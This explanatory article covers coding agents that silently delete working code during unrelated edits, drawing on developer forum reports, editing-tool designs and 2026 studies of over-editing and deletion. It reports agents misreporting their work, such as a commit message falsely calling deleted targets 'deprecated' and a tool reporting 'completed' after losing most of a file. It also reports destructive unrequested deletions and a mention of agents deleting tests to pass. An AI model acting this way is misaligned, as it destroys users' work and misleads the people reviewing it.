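# Coding agents that silently delete working code during unrelated edits

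## What have developers reported?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming requests by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Examples include Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude Code, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, lists the usual tasks as searching and reading code, editing files, writing and running tests, and saving the result to the project's history. Since at least 2024, developers have complained that agents asked to make one change also deleted unrelated code without telling them.

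Several common programming terms recur in these complaints. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, with a short message explaining them. A diff shows, line by line, what an edit added and removed. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it, whether or not anyone deleted code.

Silent deletion occurs when an agent removes working code without being asked to and does not report the removal, or reports it misleadingly. The lost code may be a whole feature, an event handler (the code that runs when a user clicks a button, for instance) or a test, though agents that delete tests to get a passing result are a somewhat separate problem. Developers also complain of losing comments, the notes in a program that colleagues rely on but the computer ignores. Silent deletion happens inside an edit,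 which distinguishes it from accidents in which an agent wipes files or data by running a command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* described one such accident, the loss of the company PocketOS's production database in April 2026, and that July Willison (2026) covered another, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted home directories by mistake.

### The Makefile commit of June 2026

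The best-documented complaint is *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it* (HEMgreen, 2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum. It describes a commit of 15 June 2026 in which the agent cut a file named api/Makefile from about 110 lines to about 31. A Makefile holds named shortcuts, called targets, so a developer can type "make deploy" to run the commands listed under that name.

Sixteen targets were gone, including those for building, formatting and testing the project, for starting and stopping a local copy of the data store Redis, and for deploying, which in this project meant merging the development code into production and pushing both. Only a help entry and a new group of targets remained. The new targets ran database migrations (scripted changes to a database's structure) over an encrypted connection. HEMgreen reported that nobody had asked the agent to remove anything. The old targets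 were thin wrappers around commands that still worked, and people had been using them as documented since April.

The agent's commit message said that it had "streamlined" the migration commands and "removed deprecated commands". Deprecated commands are ones that programmers advise against using and plan to retire, but HEMgreen says these were valid and in use. The false description is arguably worse than no mention of the deletion, because it gives a reviewer a reason to move on. The loss was also easy to miss because the commit covered some 62 files and included unrelated feature work. "make deploy" and "make redis-up" stopped working. The repair meant restoring the old contents by hand and merging the new targets into them.

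HEMgreen describes the result precisely but is much vaguer about the cause. HEMgreen listed the model as "opus 4.8 or composer 2.5", the first from Anthropic and the second from Cursor itself, and did not quote the original request. Under the steps to reproduce the fault, HEMgreen wrote "sometimes it just happens", added that it had happened on other occasions, and guessed that the agent either had not read the file before replacing it or had misunderstood what it read. Cursor replied that this sounded like an agent quality issue and asked HEMgreen to turn off privacy mode, re-create the scenario and send the request ID. HEMgreen answered "no thanks" and objected that the company should not create friction for people who report bugs. The refusal is understandable, since a fault that "just happens" is hard to re-create on demand, but the exchange ended there, so the thread does not establish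 whether the editor or the model was at fault.

### The "apply" button in 2024

Many similar complaints had appeared on the same forum before HEMgreen's. In 2024, Cursor users could ask for code in a chat panel and then click a button to apply the suggestion to a file. A second, faster model, called an apply model, then merged the suggestion into the file. *Did Cursor get more delete-happy in the past week?*, a post from that year, reports that Cursor deleted any part of a class (a group of related functions) that the suggestion didn't repeat. The poster's impression was that this happened "more than 80% of the time", but they gave no count and admitted that they didn't always catch the deletions. A warning in the custom prompt had evidently not stopped the deletions, since the poster complained of having to "keep scolding the AI".

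By the end of the year, developers were reporting that whole pages had disappeared. The first post in the thread *Cursor now deleting code indiscriminately & loosing context* gives the example of asking for one extra sentence on a page and getting back a page with only that sentence on it. Other blocks of code had been replaced with "rest of your code here", a placeholder comment that models write instead of repeating existing lines. No error appeared, and the poster noticed the losses only on returning to older work. One participant in the thread names version 0.43.1. Another user told Cursor to add code and not delete any; Cursor agreed, then produced a diff that was 90% red, meaning deletions. A third lost core functionality while adding a few lines of debugging output.

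One participant thought the problem was "probably on Cursor side, not LLM". The placeholder comments give that view some support, because a file would contain them if the merging step took an abbreviated suggestion literally, but they do not account for every case. In *Asked to add comments and composer was gonna remove big blocks*, a user of Composer, an editing mode that Cursor offered before its agent became the default, asked only for comments and received a proposal to remove most of a form. The user read the diff and rejected it. When challenged, Claude apologised for "the misunderstanding" and offered to preserve the original code, but did not explain how the proposed deletion came about.

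### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Cursor 0.46

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). In the following weeks, complaints on Cursor's forum multiplied, and users began to blame the model rather than the button. The user who started *Claude and Cursor taking too many liberties* asked for one thing and found the agent "cleaning up unrelated code and comments in another part of the file". This user argued that an agent asked to add an import (a line that makes another file's code available) should do so without rewriting the file or stripping its comments. Another user in the thread reported that "critical functionality" had been removed. In *Sonnet 3.5 > Sonnet 3.7*, a user complained that the new model "keeps deleting console logs and comments" (console logs are lines that print information for debugging). A participant in *The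 new version of Cursor is not good* lost "blocks and blocks of working valid code" because the agent mistakenly identified a problem.

*We've accidentally deleted a large portion of the code* quotes an agent's remarks from one of a user's unattended debugging sessions in Cursor 0.46. The agent noticed that an edit had removed an entire module, restored the file from version control, tried "a more careful edit", and found that a large portion was missing again. It then stopped using the editing tool and tried to change the file through terminal commands. These deletions were not silent, since the agent reported them. But the remarks suggest that the model had not meant to delete anything, so the user blamed the "edit protocol", the format in which the model sends its changes to the editor.

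An agent's diagnosis of its own tools may be wrong, though. The same user later switched to Google's Gemini, which also wrote that the tool was not applying its changes correctly. The user then concluded that Gemini had misunderstood the problem and that its remarks about the edits were misleading. It is also uncertain whether Claude 3.7 wrote the original remarks, because the user had not noted the version and only later assumed it was 3.7.

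The dispute over blame was hard to settle because developers who updated in those weeks could get a new model, a new version of the editor and a new default mode at once. *Claude and Cursor taking too many liberties* calls the result "a complicated blame game". Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025) dates version 0.46 to 19 February, five days before the new model. Cursor's *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!* announced the wider release after "a few days of ironing out the bugs". The update replaced the Chat and Composer tabs with a single menu and made Agent, the mode with the most freedom to act, the default for new and existing users.

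Some users tried to work out whether the model or the editor was at fault. In another part of *The new version of Cursor is not good*, one user said that Claude 3.7 did exactly what they wanted in Cursor 0.45 but went wrong after the update. Another went back to 0.45 and got a solution on the first attempt that 0.46 could not produce. In *Who is the over-zealous actor*, a user blamed Cursor entirely, because Claude's Sonnet models gave no trouble in the rival editor Windsurf or in Claude Code. The user who started *Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?* wrote in March 2025 that the same model was "far more tame" once Cursor 0.47 was out.

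A Cursor employee, Dan, disagreed, replying in *Claude and Cursor taking too many liberties* that Claude 3.7 was "a much more creative model" with a tendency to "colour outside the lines". Dan wrote that the company had changed nothing major "in a while" in how it handled context or generated responses, and suggested that users might go back to Claude 3.5. The person who had started the thread accepted this and decided to treat the model as the source of the problem. Others already blamed the model, including a participant in *Why is Cursor 0.48 so difficult to use?* who insisted that the newer editor versions were only part of the trouble and that Claude 3.7 had begun "deleting entire code blocks for no reason".

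The downgrades come closest to an experiment, because users changed the editor while, as far as they could tell, the model stayed the same. They are still weak evidence, because an agent can fail at a task and then succeed on a second try even when nothing has changed. Each user also compared a handful of tasks at most, and the comparisons were more about the general quality of the work than about deletion. Dan's denial covers context and response generation but not the switch to Agent as the default, which Cursor had advertised. In one reply in *Who is the over-zealous actor*, a user reported the same problem with Cursor 0.43 and Claude 3.5, and the 2024 complaints support that account. So neither Claude 3.7 nor Cursor 0.46 was necessary for an edit to destroy working code, though either may have made the problem worse.

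Many of the complaints from these weeks are about problems other than deletion. *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor*, for example, describes a model that starts editing before the user has finished explaining the problem and builds something needlessly complex. This is over-editing, which means changing more code than a correct fix requires, and it can happen without removing any existing lines.

### The same complaint about other products

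Cursor's forum is the richest source, but users of other companies' tools describe similar problems. In *Google AI Studio's Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, a user of Google's browser-based app builder asked it to tidy a file of about 1,600 lines without changing its behaviour. The tool returned a file of 400 to 500 lines with large parts of the logic missing, gave no warning, and reported the task as "completed". The request was for a refactoring, which by definition preserves behaviour, so it is hard to argue that the user had asked for too much.

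The poster inferred that Build mode was deciding which code was unnecessary. A reply to a nearly identical post, ylcm_pycm's *Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, offered a simpler explanation, that the tool rewrites every affected file in full and can't reproduce the old contents beyond a certain size. Another reply criticized the user for keeping 1,600 lines in one file, and a third promised to raise the matter with the engineering team. The one user who answered a question about how often the problem occurred said that it did not happen "too often" and that going back to an earlier version of the app was enough.

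*Codex deletes contents of large files*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a still larger loss. Codex had made a small change to a file of roughly 20,000 lines, and its display showed a modest number of altered characters. But the pull request, the proposal to merge the change into the project, replaced the entire file with a snippet, and GitHub counted 20,456 lines removed. A reviewer who relied on Codex's display would have missed the deletion. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, erdem_inaga described a similar problem in Google's Antigravity. After requests to add a few lines or update one function, large unrelated blocks disappeared from files, mostly Python ones. Someone replied to ask for the version, model, prompt and diff.

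### What forum posts can and cannot establish

Posts like these are good evidence that silent deletion happens and of how it looks to users. The posters used different products over about two years and mostly didn't refer to one another, yet they all describe a small request, a diff full of deletions and often a cheerful report of success. In at least one case, the vendor investigated and confirmed the problem. *Gemini 3 Pro deleting huge chunks of code*, a November 2025 post about Cursor 2.1.25, included a request ID, something HEMgreen later declined to supply. Cursor replied that the agent was deleting hundreds of lines of CSS, the code that controls a page's appearance, "even after you explicitly asked it not to", and recommended using other models until the company had resolved the issue.

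Forum reports don't establish how often these deletions happen. The 2024 poster's figure of more than 80% referred to clicks on the apply button. A few months later, someone in *Cursor now deleting code indiscriminately & loosing context* estimated that a file lost all its old code once in "maybe 20 answers". Neither had counted, and neither figure covers developers who had no reason to visit the forum. A participant in *People, Your Honest Opinion* acknowledged this problem: "This is a biased sample because I came here out of frustration". The reports are also biased in the other direction because they leave out deletions that developers haven't noticed.

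*Cursor deleted all the comments in my file* describes a February 2026 test in which Ned C asked Cursor three times to "clean up this code" in a file with 41 lines of comments. About 20% of the comments survived. The file that prompted the test had lost notes on legal compliance. One reader objected that "clean up" invites Cursor to remove something, so the test may not quite measure deletion during unrelated edits. Cursor's automatic setting chose the model, and Ned C sells reviews of Cursor set-ups.

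Forum posts are least useful for judging which model is worst. HEMgreen could not say which of two models had made the commit. *Issue of Unintended Deletion of Unrelated Content While Editing Code* reports that each small change to a 7,000-line file deleted several hundred lines, and blames "Cursor 3.7", apparently meaning Claude 3.7. A popular model will also get more complaints than an obscure one that behaves just as badly.

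Users who correctly sense that an agent has got worse may still blame the wrong part of it. In the spring of 2026, many users reported that Claude's work had declined, though the problem was not deleted code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problem. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the products built around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The company began investigating in early March and had fixed all three by 20 April.

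## How can the editing tool lose code the model meant to keep?

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, uses that text to change files. Code can therefore disappear even when the model's proposed edit was sound, as many of the forum users suspected. The risk depends on how the model sends its edit. It may rewrite the whole file, write an abbreviated version for a second model to merge, or quote a passage and supply its replacement.

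### Writing the whole file again

In a full-file rewrite, the model outputs every line of the new file, and the harness overwrites the old file with the result. To change one line of a 1,000-line file, the model must copy the other 999 correctly, and any it leaves out are lost. *SWE-Edit* (2026), a study of editing methods for coding agents, describes this method as robust for complex restructuring but costly and error-prone for long files.

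Most losses of this kind start with the model, since the harness saves exactly what it receives. The exception is when a response hits the model's length limit and stops partway through a file. Some software repairs the incomplete message so that it can be read, and the result may look valid even though half the file is missing. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that an agent called Pi guards against this by carrying out none of the edits in a response that hits the limit.

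An agent can also overwrite a file it has never read, which is one of HEMgreen's guesses about the Makefile. *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on improving agents' tools automatically, reproduces the instructions for a file-writing tool that fails if the agent has not read the existing file first. That rule can't ensure that the agent has read the whole file.

### Merging an abbreviated edit

To avoid copying a long file, the main model can write a draft that contains only the changed part, with placeholder comments where the unchanged code belongs. The harness must then combine this draft with the original file to produce the complete edited file. *Instant Apply*, by Continue, which makes another coding assistant, calls this the "apply" problem.

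Fixed rules were poor at placing a model's edits in a file. Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025) reports that Copilot, the company's coding assistant, first placed edits by matching strings and patterns, which worked around 50% of the time. Microsoft later had a model write an "ideal" version of the file, and ordinary software compared it with the real file to find the changes.

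Cursor had adopted a similar design earlier. On 14 May 2024 it published *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, about a model for what it called "fast apply". (Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, here about three and a half characters each.) According to Bind's summary of the post, *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply*, a powerful model planned the change in the chat panel. The apply model then used the current file, the conversation and the suggested code to write out the entire file.

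Cursor preferred rewriting the whole file to writing a diff for three reasons. A longer output gives the model more computation to reach the right answer. Models had probably seen far more complete files than diffs in training. They also handled line numbers badly, and standard diffs rely on line numbers. Cursor tested 450 edits, all to files of under 400 lines, and used Claude 3 Opus to grade the results.

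Rewriting a whole file is normally slow, because a model generates each token only after the one before it. But most of an edited file is predictable from the old one, so Cursor's technique, speculative edits, guesses a long stretch of the output and has the model check many guessed tokens at once. Fireworks, the company that ran the model for Cursor, explains that its server keeps the guess up to the first token that differs from the model's own choice, then returns to normal generation. Cursor's customised version of Meta's Llama 3 reached about 1,000 tokens per second, about 13 times its ordinary speed. Speculative edits should neither cause deletions nor prevent them, because the apply model's choice always overrides the guess, even when the model skips a function that the guess included.

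The weakness of the design is that a second model can now lose code that the first one meant to keep. As an illustration, suppose that a web page has three buttons and that a file contains an event handler for each:

```js
saveButton.onclick = () => saveDraft();
printButton.onclick = () => printPage();
deleteButton.onclick = () => deleteDraft();
```

A developer asks for a confirmation message before anything is deleted. The main model replies with the new handler and covers the other two with a placeholder comment:

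```js
// ... existing code ...
deleteButton.onclick = () => {
  if (confirm("Delete this draft?")) deleteDraft();
};
```

A correct merge copies the first two handlers and replaces the third:

```js
saveButton.onclick = () => saveDraft();
printButton.onclick = () => printPage();
deleteButton.onclick = () => {
  if (confirm("Delete this draft?")) deleteDraft();
};
```

A faulty merge copies only one of them:

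```js
saveButton.onclick = () => saveDraft();
deleteButton.onclick = () => {
  if (confirm("Delete this draft?")) deleteDraft();
};
```

The page still loads without an error and the new confirmation works, so the developer may not notice the problem until someone clicks Print. The 2024 complaints suggest a cruder failure, in which the editing tool would save the abbreviated edit, placeholder included, and lose both handlers.

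Cursor later also used the apply model for its agent. In *We shipped several upgrades to the Apply model*, a staff announcement from around version 0.44, truell20 said the model generated full-file diffs for the chat panel, Composer and the agent. One user welcomed the upgrades but replied that in files of more than about 1,000 lines the model sometimes "starts to remove existing code in the file that is not relevant".

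### Replacing a quoted passage

With a search-and-replace edit, the model quotes a passage from the file and supplies new text, which the tool swaps in. A tool that works correctly leaves the rest of the file unchanged, but code within the passage can still disappear if, for example, the model quotes forty lines and sends back thirty-five.

Cursor now uses edits of this general kind. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz write that the company gives Anthropic's models a string-replacement tool and OpenAI's models a patch format, which lists the lines to remove and add. Each developer trained its models on the format they receive, and Heule and Katz report that an unfamiliar format leads to more mistakes. The older method was still present in October 2025. *File edit card is pretty broken*, a bug report from that month on Cursor 1.7.33, mentions both a "search_replace"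 tool and an "edit_file" tool that still produced placeholder comments.

*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article about an agent called Simple Strands Agent, explains that an editing tool may replace every copy of a passage when the model meant to change only one. A short fragment may also match inside a comment or an unrelated line. The stricter tool in *AT-AT* rejects an edit if the quoted passage is missing from the file, or if it appears more than once and the agent hasn't asked to replace every occurrence. A rejected edit leaves the file intact.

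Models often get a space or an indent wrong when they quote the code they want to replace, so some tools accept approximate matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine matching rules in turn. Most of them ignore only differences in spacing or punctuation, but two look for a block with the right first and last lines and allow differences in between. For one of these rules, a similarity score of 0.3 out of 1 is enough to choose between several candidate blocks. If a colleague has added five lines to the middle of a function since the agent last read it, the agent's outdated quotation might still match, and the replacement would then erase the new lines. This risk is inferred from the rules, not from a recorded loss.

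manteins reports in *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation* that Google's Antigravity put an edit in the wrong place while working on long Japanese documents. The edit specified lines 264 to 275, but the diff began at line 98, where the new text had replaced an unrelated section. manteins saw similar corruption with both Gemini and Claude models, which suggests that the tool was at fault. However, Google could not reproduce the fault, and manteins could not share the files because they were confidential. The files were also prose rather than code, and manteins suspected that the tool mishandled Japanese characters, so the bug may be rare in ordinary programming.

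### Long files and failed edits

All three methods get harder as files grow. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and the harness decides what goes into it. Heule and Katz recall that Cursor sometimes gave its early agent, built in late 2024, compressed versions of files that users had attached, and expanded the model's requests when they covered too few lines. A model that has read only part of a file can still replace a passage safely, but to write the whole file it must invent the parts it has not read.

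The Google AI Studio file that lost most of its lines may be an example. In *Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, the user who blamed full rewrites adds that the tool falls back on an understanding of what a large file is meant to do, then follows a standing instruction to make code shorter and simpler. This user gives no source and may not work for Google, but the explanation fits how much the file shrank.

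It may also fit the repeated losses from the 7,000-line file in *Issue of Unintended Deletion of Unrelated Content While Editing Code*. That file was more than 17 times as long as anything in Cursor's 2024 test set. According to Bind, Cursor planned at the time to support files of up to 2,500 lines. But the poster didn't say how the edits were applied, and a bad merge would look the same.

The clearest measurements of how length affects the damage come from documents of many kinds, not just code. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to transform a document and then reverse the change, so a perfect model would return the original. After 20 such steps, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 out of 100 for similarity on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens (very roughly a thousand lines of code). Across the 19 models tested,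 about 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures rather than a steady buildup of small ones. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly garbled it.

These results don't transfer directly to coding agents. The tasks reorganised whole documents, which is harder than changing one function, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python files without loss. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code made the scores slightly worse, though Laban and colleagues warn that their harness was not state-of-the-art. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) offers a hint about code, from tests of edits to scripts in R, a statistical language. In pilot runs, smaller models' output degenerated when they had to regenerate a 1,000-line file, and Lamberti used search-and-replace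 edits for everything over 100 lines. Neither result establishes how often an agent silently deletes code from a file of a given length.

A failed edit to a long file can also lead to lost code if the agent then tries a riskier way to make the change. In *Edit_file failure makes model decide to delete file then recreate*, a user of Cursor 0.50.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that edits often failed on large files, or when the agent changed the same piece of code twice in one response. The agent sometimes responded by deleting the file and trying to rewrite it. According to the user, this failed "almost 10/10" times and left an empty file. Telling the agent not to do this only partly worked.

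Better models can still have their edits rejected. *Better Models*, a 2026 essay about Pi, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to their edit requests, which older Claude models did not do. In every rejected request inspected for the essay, the old and new code was correct. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. The essay offers as a best guess that Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's editing tool, which uses a different request format.

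### Agents' explanations and misleading diffs

*"Apply Method" failing*, the most detailed account of the apply model's faults on Cursor's forum, lists five kinds of error, including replacing entire files and treating placeholder comments as instructions to replace the code between them. The report is weaker evidence than its detail suggests, because the user asked the agent to write it. An agent receives the result of its edits but can't see how the apply model produced them, so its account of the cause is a guess.

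*Cursor 2 not applying edits* shows that an agent can guess poorly at why an edit failed. Cursor's agent could not edit a 250-line file and suggested four possible reasons, including the file's length and the position of the user's cursor. Cursor's staff replied that 250 lines shouldn't be too long, and OpenAI's Codex edited the same file without difficulty.

A diff can also show deletions that the edit didn't make. In *File edit card is pretty broken*, a user asked for a one-line replacement and at first saw a correct, minimal line count, but when the user opened the diff, it showed most of the file as deleted. With the "edit_file" tool, the display apparently compared the real file with the abbreviated edit, so it showed every line replaced by a placeholder as deleted. Another user saw small edits labelled "+7 -1130". The fault occurred with five models and in blank projects, and Cursor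 said it was investigating.

Some of the red diffs in other complaints may therefore have been display errors, but that can't explain the cases in which features stopped working or saved commits lacked the code. A display can also fail to show a real deletion, as Codex's did, so the saved file is better evidence than the diff shown in the editor.

### How much depends on the software?

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of the Cursor downgrades with Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. They tested 35 successive releases of the agent with the same Qwen model, hosted on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

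The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, depending on the release. Some of that spread is luck, since in about one case in eight the same release solved a task on one attempt and failed on the other. There was no significant trend across releases, and one of the earliest had the best score. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. With one update, token use jumped by 52% while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%.

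So a software update can noticeably change an agent's performance with no change to the model, which makes the suspicions about Cursor 0.46 reasonable. The study doesn't confirm them, because it covers a different product and measures fixed bugs rather than deleted code. Its finding most relevant to deletion is that drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the layer of the harness that communicates with the model and the layer that manages its context.

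A smaller experiment tested the effect of the editing tool alone. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the programmer Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026) planted simple bugs in files from React, a widely used web library, and had 16 models repair them with three edit formats. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, succeeded in 6.7% of attempts with a patch format and in 68.3% with a format in which short tags identify each line. Most of the patch failures were edits that the software could not apply, so they left bugs unfixed but erased no code. Bölük had designed the tag format, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

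## Do the models themselves change more than they were asked to?

Even a perfect editing tool will write a model's bad edit to the file. Two 2026 studies measured how closely models keep to the change a task requires, and their results seem to disagree. Models changed far more than they needed to in one study and left in place code they should have deleted in the other.

### Small bugs, large repairs

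In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started with 400 working Python functions, averaging about ten lines and never longer than 34. They planted one or two small bugs in each, such as a "<" changed to "<=", and asked models to fix the function. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest correct repair, which never touched more than two lines.

Their main measure compares the size of the model's repair with the size of that smallest one. The distance between two versions of a function is the number of code tokens (here names, operators, brackets and so on) that one must insert, delete or replace to get from one to the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If C is the corrupted function, G the correct one and M the model's repair, then:

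excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token. The smallest fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects that token and adds 25 more, its version is 125 tokens long and 26 edits away from the buggy one. The distance is then 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is 0.198, close to the study's average. If the model instead corrects the token and deletes 25 needed tokens, the distance is 26/100 and the excess is 0.25. Both kinds of mistake raise the score, so the average doesn't show whether models were adding code or deleting it.

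In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to fix a function with an off-by-one error in a single line. It deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, data type conversions and special handling of missing values. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Other models' typical repairs inserted as few as two lines.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs from five leading models, about 6% of those that passed the tests. GPT-5.5 sorted them into overlapping categories. Nearly two-thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and about as many solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. The category closest to the forum complaints, changes to the function's outputs or side effects, covered 34.7%. In one case, the original function saved processor measurements one record per line, but GPT-5.5's repair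 saved them as a single list. A program that reads one record per line could break, even though the repair passed every test. When five models independently labelled a sample, they agreed least on this category.

Letting a model reason before answering slightly reduced excess editing in most of the models compared, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with reasoning than without. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder generally fixed more bugs, but the average excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

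### Asking or training a model to keep the old code

A short instruction helped much more. Zhu and colleagues gave each model two versions of the request, one ending "Fix and complete my function" and the other adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With the extra words, mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 model settings they tried. Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt, rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller repairs did not reduce correctness on average.

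Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. On kinds of bug that were not in its training, the model solved 78.2% of tasks with an average excess of 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward covered only correctness. Training the model to copy minimal fixes worked less well. That version solved 93.2% of tasks with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% with unfamiliar ones.

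The prompting result may not carry over to agents working on whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compares 28 repair systems on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Systems with an explicit instruction to keep changes minimal made about 209% more changes than the original developers did, compared with 191% more for systems without one. The systems also differ in other ways, which could hide a real effect of the instruction.

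### Whole projects

Over-editing also looks less severe in whole projects. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes) by 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines in turn and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the blocks of program code in the models' patches were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. On a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour, however, the models did 4.5 points worse than the developers. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could probe, 89% changed what the program did, for example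 by hiding an error that it used to report.

Neither study can show how often working features disappear from large files. Zhu and colleagues strip out comments before measuring, so a model could delete every comment without affecting its score. A ten-line function also has few unrelated features to lose. Goel and colleagues study large projects, but their main figures don't separate added code from removed code. Both studies also measure excess only in repairs that passed the tests, so their figures would exclude a repair that fixed a bug but broke a tested feature by deleting it.

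### Code that models fail to remove

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the opposite habit. It compares five models' patches with the developers' patches on 197 SWE-bench Verified tasks that involved deleting code and that all five models solved. In an average task, the models kept 28% to 35% of the lines that the developer had removed.

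They had usually found the right file. Pooling the lines from all 197 tasks, which gives large deletions more weight, the models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines but removed only 45% to 52% of them. Often they put the old code behind a condition. As an illustration, suppose that a shop's program rounds every order to a whole number of dollars:

```python
amount = round(amount)
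```

A customer complains that an order of $0.40 came to nothing. A developer would delete the line. A model might write this instead:

```python
if amount >= 1:
    amount = round(amount)
```

The customer's order now has the correct total, but a $9.40 order still costs $9. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern "Guard-and-Go" and found it in 29% of the patches that passed.

Such patches pass because the tests rarely check that the old code is gone. Ebrahimi and colleagues added this check to 34 tasks with substantial deletions and ran four newer models on them. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. Some of the patches that failed the new check may still have been valid, since a bug can have more than one fix.

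### Deleting past the boundary

Ebrahimi and colleagues built the CanItDelete benchmark to study deletion separately from bug fixing. It has 200 tasks from real projects, and the correct edit for each task only removes code. The files have a median length of 1,551 lines, and each task requires cuts in at least three places. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79% of tasks correct, and the weakest got 18% correct.

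Most failures left some of the target code behind, but over half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures involved deleting too much. Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five of the models progressively more help, ending with the exact lines to remove and an instruction to keep everything else. The results below are percentages of tasks. GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3-235B are open-weight Chinese models.

| Model | Help given | Correct | Left some target code | Removed the target but made another error |
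|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 78.6 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Exact lines | 97.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 74.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exact lines | 80.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 66.5 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Exact lines | 87.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | None | 67.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Exact lines | 85.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 25.0 | 54.5 | 20.5 |
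| Qwen3-235B | Exact lines | 56.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 |

The errors in the last column include deleting beyond the marked lines and adding unrequested code. Giving the models the exact lines almost eliminated these errors for Claude Opus 4.8 but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still made one in about a sixth of tasks. Qwen3-235B made more of them with the exact lines than without. Every task was a request to delete something, though, so the results don't show how often a model removes code when asked to do something else.

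The paper's figures for deletion precision bear more directly on this question, because they cover ordinary bug reports. Deletion precision is the share of the lines a model deleted that the developer had also deleted. On the tasks that all five models solved, it averaged between 66% and 74%, depending on the model. So about a quarter to a third of the lines a model deleted in a typical successful patch were lines the developer had kept. On the tasks that all five failed, precision was 35% to 47%.

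These figures overstate the loss of working code. A diff records a changed line as one line removed and another added, so a model that fixes the bug in a different place from the developer gets a low score even if it deletes nothing that worked. The figures are best read as an upper limit on unrequested deletion, and the true amount is probably much lower.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count. The researchers took 212 past changes from eight projects written in C, including the video software FFmpeg, and gave three models the old file and the developer's description of the change. Two doctoral students inspected the results by hand. GPT-4o had deleted code unrelated to the task in nine cases, Ministral3 in six and Qwen3-Coder in five, or roughly 2.5% to 4% of attempts. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to support an escaped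 backslash in text patterns but removed the code for three other special characters, and the project's tests failed.

The models caused the losses, since each one wrote a new version of a function and the software only swapped it in for the old one. The true deletion rate was probably higher, because each patch went into only one category. One of GPT-4o's patches removed three variables unrelated to the bug, but it also failed to compile, so the results table doesn't count it as a deletion. The rate for current agents could be quite different, because two of the models were small, GPT-4o was old, and all three had a single attempt, with no chance to run the tests and notice the damage.

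### Do the studies conflict?

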